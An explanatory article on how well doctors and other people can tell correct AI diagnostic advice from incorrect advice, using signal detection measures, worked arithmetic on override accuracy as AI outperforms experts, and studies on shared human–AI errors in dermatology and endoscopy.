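# Can experts still tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice as AI becomes more accurate than they are?

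## How the ability to spot wrong AI advice is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now suggest diagnoses to doctors from scans, skin photographs, endoscopy videos and written case notes. The doctor usually makes the final decision, and overrides the AI if that decision differs from its suggestion. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems as a safeguard, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists error detection among the things that make such oversight effective. Doctors can serve as a check on the AI only if they reject wrong suggestions more often than right ones. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science have tested how well people do this. The question has become more pressing because AI systems are now more accurate on some diagnostic tasks than the experts who check them.

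In an experiment that Vodrahalli and colleagues published in 2022, dermatologists looked at photographs of skin lesions and marked each one on a sliding scale from benign to malignant. They then saw an AI model's verdict, either "benign" or "malignant", and could move the slider. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the data, reports that the model was right on 83% of the images.

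The verdict on any one image is either correct or incorrect, and the dermatologist either accepts it or overrides it. That makes four outcomes:

| | The dermatologist accepts | The dermatologist overrides |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is correct | Right final answer | Wrong final answer (under-reliance) |
| The AI is incorrect | Wrong final answer (over-reliance) | Right final answer |

"Correct" here means matching the reference standard, the study's source for the true answer, such as a biopsy result or an agreed expert reading. The table also assumes a task with two possible answers. When there are many, as in most of general medicine, a doctor can reject a wrong suggestion and still make a wrong diagnosis.

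Two rates summarise the table. The acceptance rate of correct advice is the share of correct AI outputs the expert follows, and the acceptance rate of incorrect advice is the share of incorrect outputs the expert follows. Ideally the first would be 100% and the second 0%. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that people in experiments often fall well short of this, which suggests they have trouble telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

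### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose a dermatologist reviews 100 images with a model that is right on 83 and wrong on 17. The dermatologist can score 83% by accepting every verdict without looking at the images. A colleague accepts 75 of the 83 correct verdicts (90%) and 9 of the 17 incorrect ones (53%). With 75 correct acceptances and 8 correct overrides, the colleague also scores 83%, but accepts correct verdicts more often than incorrect ones and so has some ability to find the model's mistakes. Accuracy alone does not show this difference. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, noting that people who merely comply with an accurate system can perform well.

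A score that adds good acceptances to good overrides has the same weakness. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants received AI advice with a written explanation and others received the advice alone. Explanations raised the combined score. Participants accepted correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without them. They overrode incorrect advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference well within chance. The researchers caution that the higher score is not evidence that explanations made people better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

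Counting only the errors that people catch does not help either. Some researchers plant wrong AI outputs and count how many of them people notice, but someone who rejects everything would catch them all. To learn whether an expert can tell good advice from bad, researchers need to measure how often the expert accepts correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice, then combine the two rates in a way that does not reward a general habit of saying yes or no.

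### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory offers a way to measure how well experts tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Psychologists and statisticians developed it in the 1950s to analyse decisions that people make on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint tone sounded. When applied to AI advice, it assumes that each suggestion gives the expert some impression of how plausible it is. Because some correct advice looks odd and some incorrect advice looks convincing, these impressions form two overlapping bell curves when plotted from implausible to plausible, one for correct advice and one for incorrect advice. The further apart the curves are, the better the expert can tell the two kinds of advice apart. The expert also has a cut-off for plausibility and accepts any suggestion that seems more plausible than that.

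Nobody can observe the curves, but the two acceptance rates give away their position relative to the cut-off. The tool for this is the z-score, which turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% has a z-score of 0, a rate of 84% has one of about 1, and a rate of 16% has one of about −1. Two quantities follow:

d′ = z(acceptance rate of correct advice) − z(acceptance rate of incorrect advice)

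c = −½ × [z(acceptance rate of correct advice) + z(acceptance rate of incorrect advice)]

Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two curves. When d′ is zero, the expert cannot tell right advice from wrong and accepts both equally often. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. When c is zero, the expert has no bias and accepts correct advice as often as he or she rejects incorrect advice. An expert with a positive c is reluctant to accept advice, whether right or wrong, and one with a negative c accepts it readily.

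Suppose one expert accepts 69% of correct advice and 31% of incorrect advice, while a more trusting expert accepts 93% and 69%. Both have a d′ of about 1, so they are about equally good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They differ only in c, which is 0 for the first expert and about −1 for the more trusting one. Subtracting the raw percentages instead of their z-scores gives gaps of 38 and 24 percentage points, which makes the more trusting expert look worse at spotting errors.

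For the dermatologist who accepted 75 of 83 correct verdicts and 9 of 17 incorrect ones, d′ is about 1.2 and c about −0.7. Neither can be calculated directly for the dermatologist who accepted everything, because a rate of 100% has no finite z-score. A common remedy is to count half a case in each group as rejected. The two rates then become 99.4% and 97.1%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 for somebody who never looked at the images. This happens because half a case is a larger share of the 17 incorrect verdicts than of the 83 correct ones. Any d′ based on near-total acceptance and a handful of AI errors is therefore suspect.

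The formulas also assume that the two curves are normal and equally wide. If they are not, d′ can change even when only the cut-off has moved, so comparisons between cautious and trusting experts become less reliable.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed treating human oversight of AI as a signal detection problem. They argue that oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and that researchers should separate people's sensitivity to errors from their tendency to report them. They treat the AI's error as the signal. The formulas above follow Berger and colleagues, who build on that proposal but treat correct advice as the signal. Switching the signal leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c.

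Discrimination also depends on the AI's errors, because even a skilled expert can score above zero only if they have some means of noticing them. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all of an AI's errors were random in this sense, the best policy would be to always follow the AI if it were better than the expert on average, and never follow it if it were worse.

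### All cases or only disagreements

Researchers calculate acceptance rates in two ways, which can give very different results for the same expert. The first is the share of all cases in which the expert's final answer matches the AI's advice. The second is how often the expert switched in cases where their first answer differed from the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both, as the "agreement fraction" and the "switch fraction" respectively.

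In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They exclude agreements because, if a dermatologist and the AI both recommend a biopsy and the dermatologist orders one, nobody can tell whose recommendation was followed. Schemmer and colleagues add an ethical reason for separating the two cases. A doctor who abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI's advice is in a different position from one who would have missed the disease anyway, although both end up agreeing with a wrong AI.

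When all cases are counted, an endoscopist who never looks at the AI's output can still seem to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If the endoscopist and the AI are both competent, they will often agree when the AI is correct. They will agree less often when it is incorrect, because the endoscopist's own knowledge frequently leads to the right answer. The endoscopist therefore "accepts" a larger share of correct than of incorrect advice and has a positive d′, without having judged any advice. When only disagreements are counted, the endoscopist never switches to the AI's answer, so the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice are both zero and show no sign of discrimination.

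The patient is affected by how many AI errors survive into the final decision, and measuring that requires all cases. Counting only disagreements is better for testing whether experts can tell who is mistaken when the AI contradicts them. This test is hard because, with two possible answers, the AI is right in a disagreement exactly when the expert is wrong, so experts have to sense their own mistakes. Very good experts make few mistakes, and the ones they do make may be the least obvious, so greater skill could well raise d′ over all cases without raising it over disagreements.

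The narrower count also requires an experiment in which people answer once before they see the AI's advice and once after. Raees and Papangelis found this sequence in 20 of their 22 studies. Someone who has just committed to an answer may be more likely to defend it than someone who sees the image and the AI's reading together, so the procedure itself could lower acceptance of the AI's advice.

### Appropriate reliance

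Researchers often study this topic under the name "appropriate reliance". Schemmer and colleagues measure it with two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to correct advice when their first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is incorrect. On a task with two possible answers, relative AI reliance equals the acceptance rate of correct advice on disagreements, and relative self-reliance equals 100% minus the acceptance rate of incorrect advice on disagreements.

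Researchers have to read the two ratios together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more correct advice when explanations included examples than when they were based on features alone. But people who saw examples also gave up their own correct answers more often than people who saw no explanation. Greater willingness to accept advice would produce differences like these, even if people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice stayed the same.

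Schemmer and colleagues then define appropriate reliance by its result. Reliance is appropriate if the person with AI advice performs better than both the person alone and the AI alone:

accuracy with advice > max(unaided human accuracy, AI accuracy)

This is a much stricter requirement than a positive d′. The dermatologist with a d′ of 1.2 does not meet it, because a score of 83% only equals the AI's. In their review, Raees and Papangelis quote a looser wording that requires only the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

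Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance case by case according to whether the advice turned out to be correct, because even an ideal decision-maker would accept some wrong advice when accepting it was the better choice given the information available. They propose comparing a person's score with those of two imaginary decision-makers who make the best possible use of the same information. One can accept as much advice as is useful, while the other must accept advice exactly as often as the real person does. The gap between the real person's score and this constrained decision-maker's is discrimination loss, since the two differ only in which advice they accept. The gap between the two imaginary decision-makers' scores is reliance loss, which comes from accepting too much or too little advice. The division resembles that between d′ and c, but both losses are measured in the payoff from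 decisions, so a mistake that barely lowers the payoff adds little to either.

### A worked example from ten datasets

Berger and colleagues provide the broadest set of advice-taking rates. They gathered ten datasets, with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases, in order to compare AI advice with a procedure in which a second person breaks ties between human and AI. The tasks range from skin cancer to hotel reviews:

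| Task | People | Judgements | AI accuracy | Source of acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, biopsy or not | 20 dermatologists | 480 | 83% | Same people before and after advice |
| Melanoma or harmless mole | 109 dermatologists | 1,508 | 80% | Same people before and after advice |
| Colonoscopy lesions | 10 experienced endoscopists | 5,040 | 79% | Same people in two sessions |
| Colonoscopy lesions | 11 less experienced endoscopists | 5,544 | 79% | Same people in two sessions |
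| Deepfake videos | 304 laypeople | 3,044 | 78% | Same people before and after advice |
| Criminal rearrest | 271 laypeople | 5,753 | 67% | Same people before and after advice |
| Truth of news headlines | 241 laypeople | 9,640 | 52% | Separate groups |
| Fake hotel reviews | 80 laypeople | 1,600 | 87% | Separate groups |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | 92 laypeople | 4,650 | 84% | Separate groups |
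| Sentiment of book reviews | 91 laypeople | 4,550 | 84% | Separate groups |

When people initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted its advice in 34% of the cases in which it was correct and 20% of those in which it was incorrect. The z-scores of these rates are about −0.41 and −0.84, which give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. The low d′ means that people could only weakly tell correct advice from incorrect advice. With the same d′ and no bias toward accepting or rejecting advice, they would accept about 58% of correct and 42% of incorrect advice. The positive c means that they were reluctant to change their minds, whether or not the advice was correct.

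These two values were calculated from the pooled rates, not averaged over individuals. Berger and colleagues also estimated d′ and c for each dataset separately and found large differences, so 0.43 may not describe any one group. The pooled rates also have weaknesses. In the four datasets with separate groups, nobody answered both before and after advice, so the researchers inferred acceptance from how much closer the advised group's answers were to the AI's than the unadvised group's answers were. In the colonoscopy data, the two sessions were at least two weeks apart, so an endoscopist who judged a lesion differently the second time could appear to have taken the AI's advice.

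The same people seem reluctant to accept advice when only cases of initial disagreement are counted, but eager to accept it when all cases are counted. Out of every 100 cases, the AI was correct in 77, and people initially disagreed with it in 21 of those. It was incorrect in the other 23, and people initially disagreed with it in 13 of those. If people kept their answer whenever the AI agreed with them, as Berger and colleagues also assume in their model, they accepted about 82% of correct advice and 55% of incorrect advice across all cases. This gives a d′ of about 0.80 and a c of about −0.52.

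Most of the higher d′ reflects people's own knowledge of the task rather than their ability to judge advice. On the same figures, people who ignored the AI entirely would have matched it in 73% of the cases where it was correct and 43% of those where it was incorrect. That gives a d′ of about 0.77, which is nearly all of the 0.80. The shares are rounded averages over very different tasks, so the second decimal means little, but the two values are close even without it.

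Specialists made only 7,028 of the judgements (17%), all in the first three datasets in the table. Another 5,544 come from endoscopists who had performed fewer than 500 colonoscopies, and the rest from laypeople, most of them recruited online. Expertise may matter less here than one would expect. In the five studies that recorded the same people with and without AI, Berger and colleagues grouped participants by their accuracy without AI and found no systematic differences in d′ or c between high and low performers. However, they ranked people within each task and did not compare specialists with laypeople. The wider literature has little evidence on this point, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

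## What changes arithmetically when the AI becomes more accurate than the expert

An AI can become more accurate than the expert who checks it without the expert getting any worse. A simple model shows which measures of the expert's usefulness change when this happens. Let p be the expert's accuracy without seeing any AI output, and let q be the AI's accuracy. The task has two equally common answers, such as "benign" and "malignant", and the expert and the AI are each equally accurate on both kinds of case. Their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to fail on cases the expert gets wrong than on any others. Condorcet used a model of this kind in 1785 to study the accuracy of group votes, and *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) reviews the results that later scholars built on it.

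Suppose the expert always keeps their own answer, like the endoscopist who never looked at the AI's output. The expert then disagrees with wrong advice whenever the expert is right, at rate p, and with right advice whenever the expert is wrong, at rate 1 − p. An expert with an unaided accuracy of 80% therefore rejects 80% of wrong advice and 20% of right advice. Over all cases, discrimination is

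d′ = z(p) − z(1 − p) = 2z(p)

which comes to about 1.68 for this expert, with a response bias of zero. The AI's accuracy does not appear in the formula, so the expert has the same d′ whether the AI is right 70% or 99% of the time. Only the expert's own accuracy matters: d′ is about 1.05 for an expert who is right on 70% of cases and 2.56 for one who is right on 90%. People's behaviour fits this pattern in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), an experiment in which participants judged whether videos showed something flowing or stalled, with an assistant that was right 75% of the time. Those who were more accurate at the start agreed more often with correct recommendations and disagreed more often with incorrect ones.

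### How often an override is right

An expert who keeps their own answer overrides the AI in every disagreement. The override is right when the expert is right and the AI wrong, which happens in a share p(1 − q) of all cases. It is wrong when the AI is right and the expert wrong, in a share q(1 − p). Hence:

share of overrides that are right = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

For an expert with p = 0.80, 1,000 cases work out as follows:

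| AI accuracy (q) | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 80% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 90% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 95% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 99% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The share falls mainly because there are fewer AI errors to correct. Wrong overrides are the expert's own mistakes on cases the AI gets right. Their number rises slowly towards 200, the total number of mistakes the expert makes, so the expert would disagree with even a perfect AI in a fifth of cases.

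Overrides stop improving accuracy on average when the AI's accuracy, q, equals the expert's, p. Above that point, wrong overrides outnumber right ones by q − p of all cases. For example, if the expert is 80% accurate and the AI is 90% accurate, the expert corrects 80 AI errors per 1,000 cases but spoils 180 correct answers, so the final accuracy is 10 percentage points below the AI's. The expert's ability to tell right advice from wrong does not change at q = p. When the AI is 99% accurate, the expert is still four times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, although 96% of the overrides are then mistakes.

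The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues collected offer a rough check on the formula. In 21 of every 100 cases people first disagreed with an AI that was right, and in 13 they first disagreed with one that was wrong. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, this implies that people alone were right about 69% of the time. With p = 0.69 and q = 0.77, the formula predicts that 40% of overrides would be right if people always kept their first answer, close to the 38% (13 of 34) in the data. The formula is less accurate on how often people and AI disagree, predicting 40% of cases when the observed figure is 34%. Disagreement would be lower if people and AI tended to make the same errors, but pooling easy tasks with hard ones could also lower it.

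### Why the expert's answer alone cannot settle a disagreement

When the expert and the AI disagree on a yes/no question, the expert's answer is always the opposite of the AI's, so it cannot be used to separate the disagreements in which the AI is wrong from those in which it is right. Someone who knows only the two answers and how accurate each party usually is has to treat every disagreement alike, so their d′ over disagreements is zero. The best they can do is side with whichever party is more accurate.

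This is a special case of a theorem that Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982. As Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, explain it, the most accurate way to combine independent yes/no judges is a vote in which each judge has a weight of

log [p / (1 − p)]

where p is that judge's accuracy. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that the judge is right: 4 to 1 for an accuracy of 80% and 9 to 1 for 90%. Their proof also gives the odds that one side of a split vote is right, which are the odds of the judges on that side multiplied together, divided by the same product for the other side. With one expert at 4 to 1 and one AI at 9 to 1, the odds that the expert is right are 4 to 9, or 31%, as in the table.

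With only two judges, the vote with more weight always decides the outcome. *Ranking of weighted majority rules* calls giving all the weight to the most qualified member the "expert rule". Here that member would be the AI, not the human expert. Guo and colleagues reach the same point from decision theory, where their baseline for a human and an AI together is the better of the two alone.

Weaker judges can still be useful in larger groups. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, Shapley and Grofman consider five independent judges, two of them right 90% of the time and three right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one of the stronger judges alone. If the three weaker judges vote only when the two stronger ones disagree and so cancel each other out, the group is right 92.7% of the time.

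### How strong the evidence must be

To pick out the AI's mistakes, an expert needs something beyond a yes or no. This could be a sense of how sure they are, a flaw they notice in the AI's output or a fact about the patient. Such evidence is useful to the extent that it turns up more often in disagreements where the AI is wrong than in disagreements where it is right. Since the odds start at p(1 − q) to q(1 − p), an override is more likely right than wrong only if the evidence is at least this many times likelier when the AI is wrong:

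q(1 − p) / [p(1 − q)]

For the expert with p = 0.80, the ratio is 1 when the AI is also 80% accurate, 2.25 at 90%, 4.75 at 95% and about 25 at 99%.

The formula that Berger and colleagues use for the accuracy of people with AI advice gives the same threshold. It adds up the cases in which both are right, the person rejects wrong advice, or the person adopts right advice. The total exceeds the AI's accuracy only if, in disagreements, the rejection rate for wrong advice divided by the rate for right advice is greater than the ratio above. In their data, people who disagreed with the AI rejected wrong advice 80% of the time and right advice 66% of the time, a ratio of 1.2, but they needed about 1.6 (21 divided by 13). The overrides that remained after people had seen the advice were right about 43% of the time, slightly better than the 38% they would have achieved by never changing their minds.

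An expert's sense of confidence can be enough to improve on the accuracy of a moderately better AI. For example, the expert with 80% accuracy might feel sure in half of all cases, and be right in 95% of those and 65% of the rest. The expert is then 4.75 times as likely to feel sure when right as when wrong. If the AI has 90% accuracy, the expert should override it when sure and accept its advice when unsure, which gives a combined accuracy of 92.5%. If the AI has 95% accuracy, overriding it when sure gives the same accuracy as always accepting its advice. At 99%, the expert should accept the AI's advice even when sure.

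A colleague's opinion can also serve as evidence. If two experts are each 80% accurate and judge independently, the second is 4 times as likely to side with the first when the AI is wrong as when it is right. When they agree, their joint odds of being right are 16 to 1, the same as those of an AI that is about 94% accurate. Their agreement therefore justifies overriding an AI that is 90% accurate, but not one that is 95% accurate. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses letting a second person break ties. Across different levels of human and AI accuracy, this procedure beat both the AI alone and a majority of three people only if the AI was slightly more accurate than the people. With experts who are 80% accurate, it beats the AI alone until the AI's accuracy reaches about 94%.

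The rising threshold makes any fixed level of discrimination less useful. The next table is for an expert with p = 0.80 and a d′ of 1 over disagreements, more than double the 0.43 calculated from the pooled data of Berger and colleagues. The expert also uses the best possible cut-off for rejecting advice, which few real people would manage.

| AI accuracy | Evidence needed to override | Wrong advice rejected, in disagreements | Right advice rejected, in disagreements | Final accuracy |
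|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.58 | 85% | 52% | 83.2% |
| 80% | 1 | 69% | 31% | 86.1% |
| 90% | 2.25 | 38% | 9% | 91.3% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 14% | 2% | 95.2% |
| 99% | 25 | 0.3% | 0.01% | 99.0% |

The expert can tell right advice from wrong equally well in every row, but the best cut-off moves towards acceptance as the AI becomes more accurate. When the AI is 99% accurate, the expert should accept almost all of its errors. An onlooker who saw only the errors the expert missed could wrongly conclude that the expert had lost the ability to spot them. Guo and colleagues measure the value of combining a human and an AI by how much an ideal decision-maker using both gains over the better of the two alone. In this example the gain is 6.1 percentage points when expert and AI are equally accurate, 1.3 points at an AI accuracy of 90%, 0.2 points at 95% and practically nothing at 99%.

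Real people do not always move their cut-off this far. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. Douer and Meyer measured how much of each person's decisions was not determined by the system's output, and compared that with the amount for a perfectly rational person. The two matched well, except that participants who were poor at the task relied too little on systems much better than they were, and so contributed more to the outcome than they should have.

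### When one kind of error costs more

So far every mistake has counted the same, but in medicine a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy. How much evidence a dermatologist needs to override the AI therefore depends on the direction of the disagreement. If the AI calls a lesion benign and the dermatologist thinks it malignant, wrongly overriding the AI leads to an unnecessary biopsy, while wrongly accepting its advice leads to a missed melanoma. If the AI calls the lesion malignant and the dermatologist thinks it benign, the consequences are reversed.

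Douer and Meyer give the standard rule from signal detection theory. A person should report a disease when the evidence for it is at least

[(1 − P) / P] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

times likelier if the disease is present than if it is absent, where P is the probability of disease before the person weighs that evidence. When an AI has already given its verdict, P becomes the probability of disease given that verdict. After a "benign" from an AI with 90% accuracy, P is 10% and the first term is 9. If a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, the dermatologist needs evidence worth 0.9. The dermatologist's own answer of "malignant" is already worth 4, so any further evidence need only be worth 0.9 / 4, or about 0.23. A figure below 1 means that the dermatologist should order the biopsy even if the further evidence leans somewhat towards the AI's verdict.

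With p = 0.80 and misses ten times as costly as false alarms, the thresholds are:

| AI accuracy | Equal costs | AI says benign, expert says malignant | AI says malignant, expert says benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.25 | 0.23 | 22.5 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 0.48 | 47.5 |
| 99% | 25 | 2.5 | 248 |

An expert can therefore be right to routinely overrule a more accurate AI, provided every override is in the cautious direction. In this example, the dermatologist should biopsy on their own judgement alone until the AI's accuracy reaches about 98%. Once the AI is more accurate than the dermatologist, most of those biopsies would find nothing, so a low share of correct overrides does not by itself prove poor judgement.

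If only one lesion in ten is malignant, the rarity of disease nearly cancels out the extra weight given to misses. A "malignant" verdict from either the dermatologist or the AI then deserves more suspicion, and at an AI accuracy of 90%, the threshold for overriding a "benign" verdict rises ninefold, from 0.23 to about 2. Developers can also account for the harm of misses by setting the AI to flag more lesions. Its "benign" verdicts are then wrong less often, and a dermatologist who still gives misses tenfold weight should start from that lower error rate instead of the AI's overall accuracy. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* addresses the wider problem by deriving the best way to combine advisers, given their abilities and the decision-maker's preferences.

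### Several answers, shared errors and private information

A doctor choosing among many diagnoses can disagree with the AI when both are wrong. Suppose two wrong answers almost never coincide. With p = 0.80 and q = 0.90, the share of overrides that are right is then 29%, compared with 31% in the yes/no model. The difference is small because the doctor and the AI are seldom both wrong. On harder cases they are both wrong more often, and with p = 0.50 and q = 0.70 the share falls from 30% to 23%. Overriding still breaks even at q = p, even though fewer than half of the overrides are then right, because replacing one wrong diagnosis with another does not lower accuracy. With many options, a doctor can also notice that a diagnosis is wrong without knowing the correct one. This is impossible in the yes/no model, where rejecting one answer means giving the other.

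Berend and Kontorovich single out independence as the truly restrictive assumption. Without it, even well-founded confidence can mislead an expert. Suppose an expert feels sure in 100 cases and is right in 95. If the AI makes no mistakes on these cases, the two disagree only on the expert's five errors, so every override of the AI is wrong. If the AI instead errs independently on 10% of the cases, about two thirds of the overrides are right, even though the expert's confidence is no more accurate than before.

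Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a general version of this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that each party's stated probabilities are calibrated, so that events given a 95% chance happen 95% of the time. They show that if a fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a yes/no decision never does worse than the less accurate party, it must essentially always follow the same party. It may switch only when the other party is completely certain, because a calibrated party who is certain is never wrong. Averaging the probabilities can therefore do worse than either party alone, and so can following whichever party is more confident. Either method may still work well in a particular clinic, because the theorem concerns guarantees across all possible situations. Knowing whether it does requires assuming independent errors or collecting data on how often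 the expert is right when the AI disagrees.

The exception for certainty suggests letting the AI decide and having the expert step in only for obvious mistakes, as Peng and colleagues also propose. Information that the AI lacks is a likely source of such certainty. A dermatologist may know that the dark spot in a photograph is ink from a surgical marker, or have a biopsy report that the AI never received. Such a fact can be far stronger evidence than 25 to 1, enough to justify overriding even an AI with 99% accuracy. Studies that give the expert and the AI only the same image leave such facts out, so their estimates of p may be too low for a clinic where the expert also has the patient's history. The expert still has to look up the history and compare it with the AI's answer, and the more accurate the AI is, the more cases they must check to find one error.

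## Whether AI and experts fail on the same cases

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the AI is as likely to err on the cases an expert gets wrong as on the others. Without that assumption, we need two figures for the expert's unaided accuracy, *a* on the cases the AI gets wrong and *b* on the cases it gets right. If errors are independent, both equal the expert's overall accuracy, p. If the expert and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, *a* is lower than *b*.

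### When discrimination falls to chance

Take a yes/no task again, and an expert who always keeps their own answer. This expert agrees with right advice at rate *b* and with wrong advice at rate 1 − *a*, so discrimination over all cases is

d′ = z(*b*) − z(1 − *a*) = z(*b*) + z(*a*)

This is zero when *a* = 1 − *b*. The expert then agrees with the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, so a disagreement reveals nothing about the advice. The next table is for an expert with *b* = 0.85 and an AI that is right on 95% of cases:

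| Expert's accuracy on the AI's errors (*a*) | d′ | Expert's overall accuracy | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2.07 | 85.0% | 23% |
| 0.50 | 1.04 | 83.3% | 15% |
| 0.30 | 0.51 | 82.3% | 10% |
| 0.15 | 0 | 81.5% | 5% |

In the bottom row, 5% of overrides are right, which matches the AI's error rate, so the expert would do as well by overriding cases at random. But the expert's overall accuracy differs by only 3.5 percentage points between the top and bottom rows, so a study that reports only accuracy could easily miss the decline in the expert's overrides.

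A better AI could make experts useless as checkers mainly by failing on the same cases they do. If developers fix the errors that experts can spot and leave the ones that experts also make, *a* falls even though the experts are as skilled as before.

Suppose that 80% of skin lesions are easy and 20% are hard, and that a dermatologist is right on 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. If an AI is wrong on 20% of each kind, the dermatologist's d′ for telling its correct advice from its incorrect advice is 1.68. If the AI is right on 95% of lesions and errs only on hard ones, d′ falls to about 0.67. Raising the AI's accuracy to 99% only lowers d′ to about 0.60, because all the AI's errors were already on hard lesions.

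Discrimination reaches zero only if the AI's errors also mislead experts. When *b* is above 0.5, a d′ of zero requires *a* to be below 0.5, meaning that experts do worse than chance on the cases the AI gets wrong. A dermatologist with a *b* of 0.85 who guesses on those cases still has a d′ of 1.04. For d′ to be zero, most of the melanomas that the AI misses would have to look harmless to the dermatologist too. However, a d′ of 1.04 may be of little practical use, because it can come entirely from easy lesions on which the dermatologist and the AI agree. A dermatologist who guesses on every hard lesion rejects right and wrong advice on those lesions equally often.

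When a task has many possible answers, the expert and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree. The expert then accepts wrong advice at a rate of at most 1 − *a*, so the formula gives a lower limit for d′.

### Measuring the overlap

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure how much a language model's errors overlap with their clinicians' errors before adopting the model. Clinicians would first record their own diagnoses, and the hospital would then run the model on the same information. Each case falls into one of four groups: both right, only the model wrong, only the clinician wrong, or both wrong. The double-fault rate is the share of cases where both are wrong. If errors were independent, it would equal the clinician's error rate multiplied by the model's.

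Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of 1,000 cases in which only the clinician is wrong on 80, only the model is wrong on 60, and both are wrong on 15. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 7 cases, so the overlap is 2.1 times what chance would give. They suggest that a hospital might reject a model if this ratio is above 1.2.

The clinician can still catch errors with an overlap of this size. The clinician is right on 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong (*a* = 0.80) and on 845 of the other 925 (*b* = 0.91). On a yes/no task, that gives a d′ of about 2.2, compared with 2.6 if the error rates were the same but the errors were independent. At those error rates, d′ would fall to zero only if the clinician were also wrong on about 73 of the model's 75 errors.

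Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use a related measure, excess joint error. It is the double-fault rate minus the rate that independence predicts. Writing it as C, and the AI's accuracy as q,

share of cases where the expert is right and the AI wrong = p(1 − q) − C

With both accuracies fixed, every additional shared error removes one AI error that the expert could have corrected.

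All these measures need many AI errors, and accurate systems make few. An AI with 95% accuracy makes about 50 errors in 1,000 cases, so an estimate of 0.50 for *a* has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. At 99% accuracy, the AI makes about 10 errors and the margin is 31 points. Amoei and colleagues calculate that, at the error rates in their example, even a pair with independent errors would pass their test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. They know of no published four-way breakdown for unaided clinicians and a language model on a hospital's own cases.

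A clinician's and a model's answers can also overlap more once the two work together, so a model that has seen the clinician's answer is a poor source of independent advice. Amoei and colleagues cite a later analysis of 58 cases sampled from a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues. The model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, but listed all of them in 3% when it answered first.

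### Hard images for AI and dermatologists

One reason to expect AI and experts to fail on some of the same cases is that some cases may be hard for both. Amoei and colleagues cite a software experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had explained that such shared failures are to be expected because some inputs are hard for any program, however it is designed.

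In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in magnified photographs of skin lesions. They trained five neural networks to sort the images into eight diagnoses, and all five misclassified the same images more often than expected by chance. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the images that every network had misclassified and 80 that every network had classified correctly.

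The researchers compared the dermatologists' majority diagnosis with the dataset's label using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.61 on the images the networks got right and 0.08 on the difficult ones. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the difficult images. Poor image quality explains only part of this. Blur or other image defects gave the dermatologists trouble on 18 of the 270 images, which is less than a tenth of the difficult group even if all 18 belonged to it.

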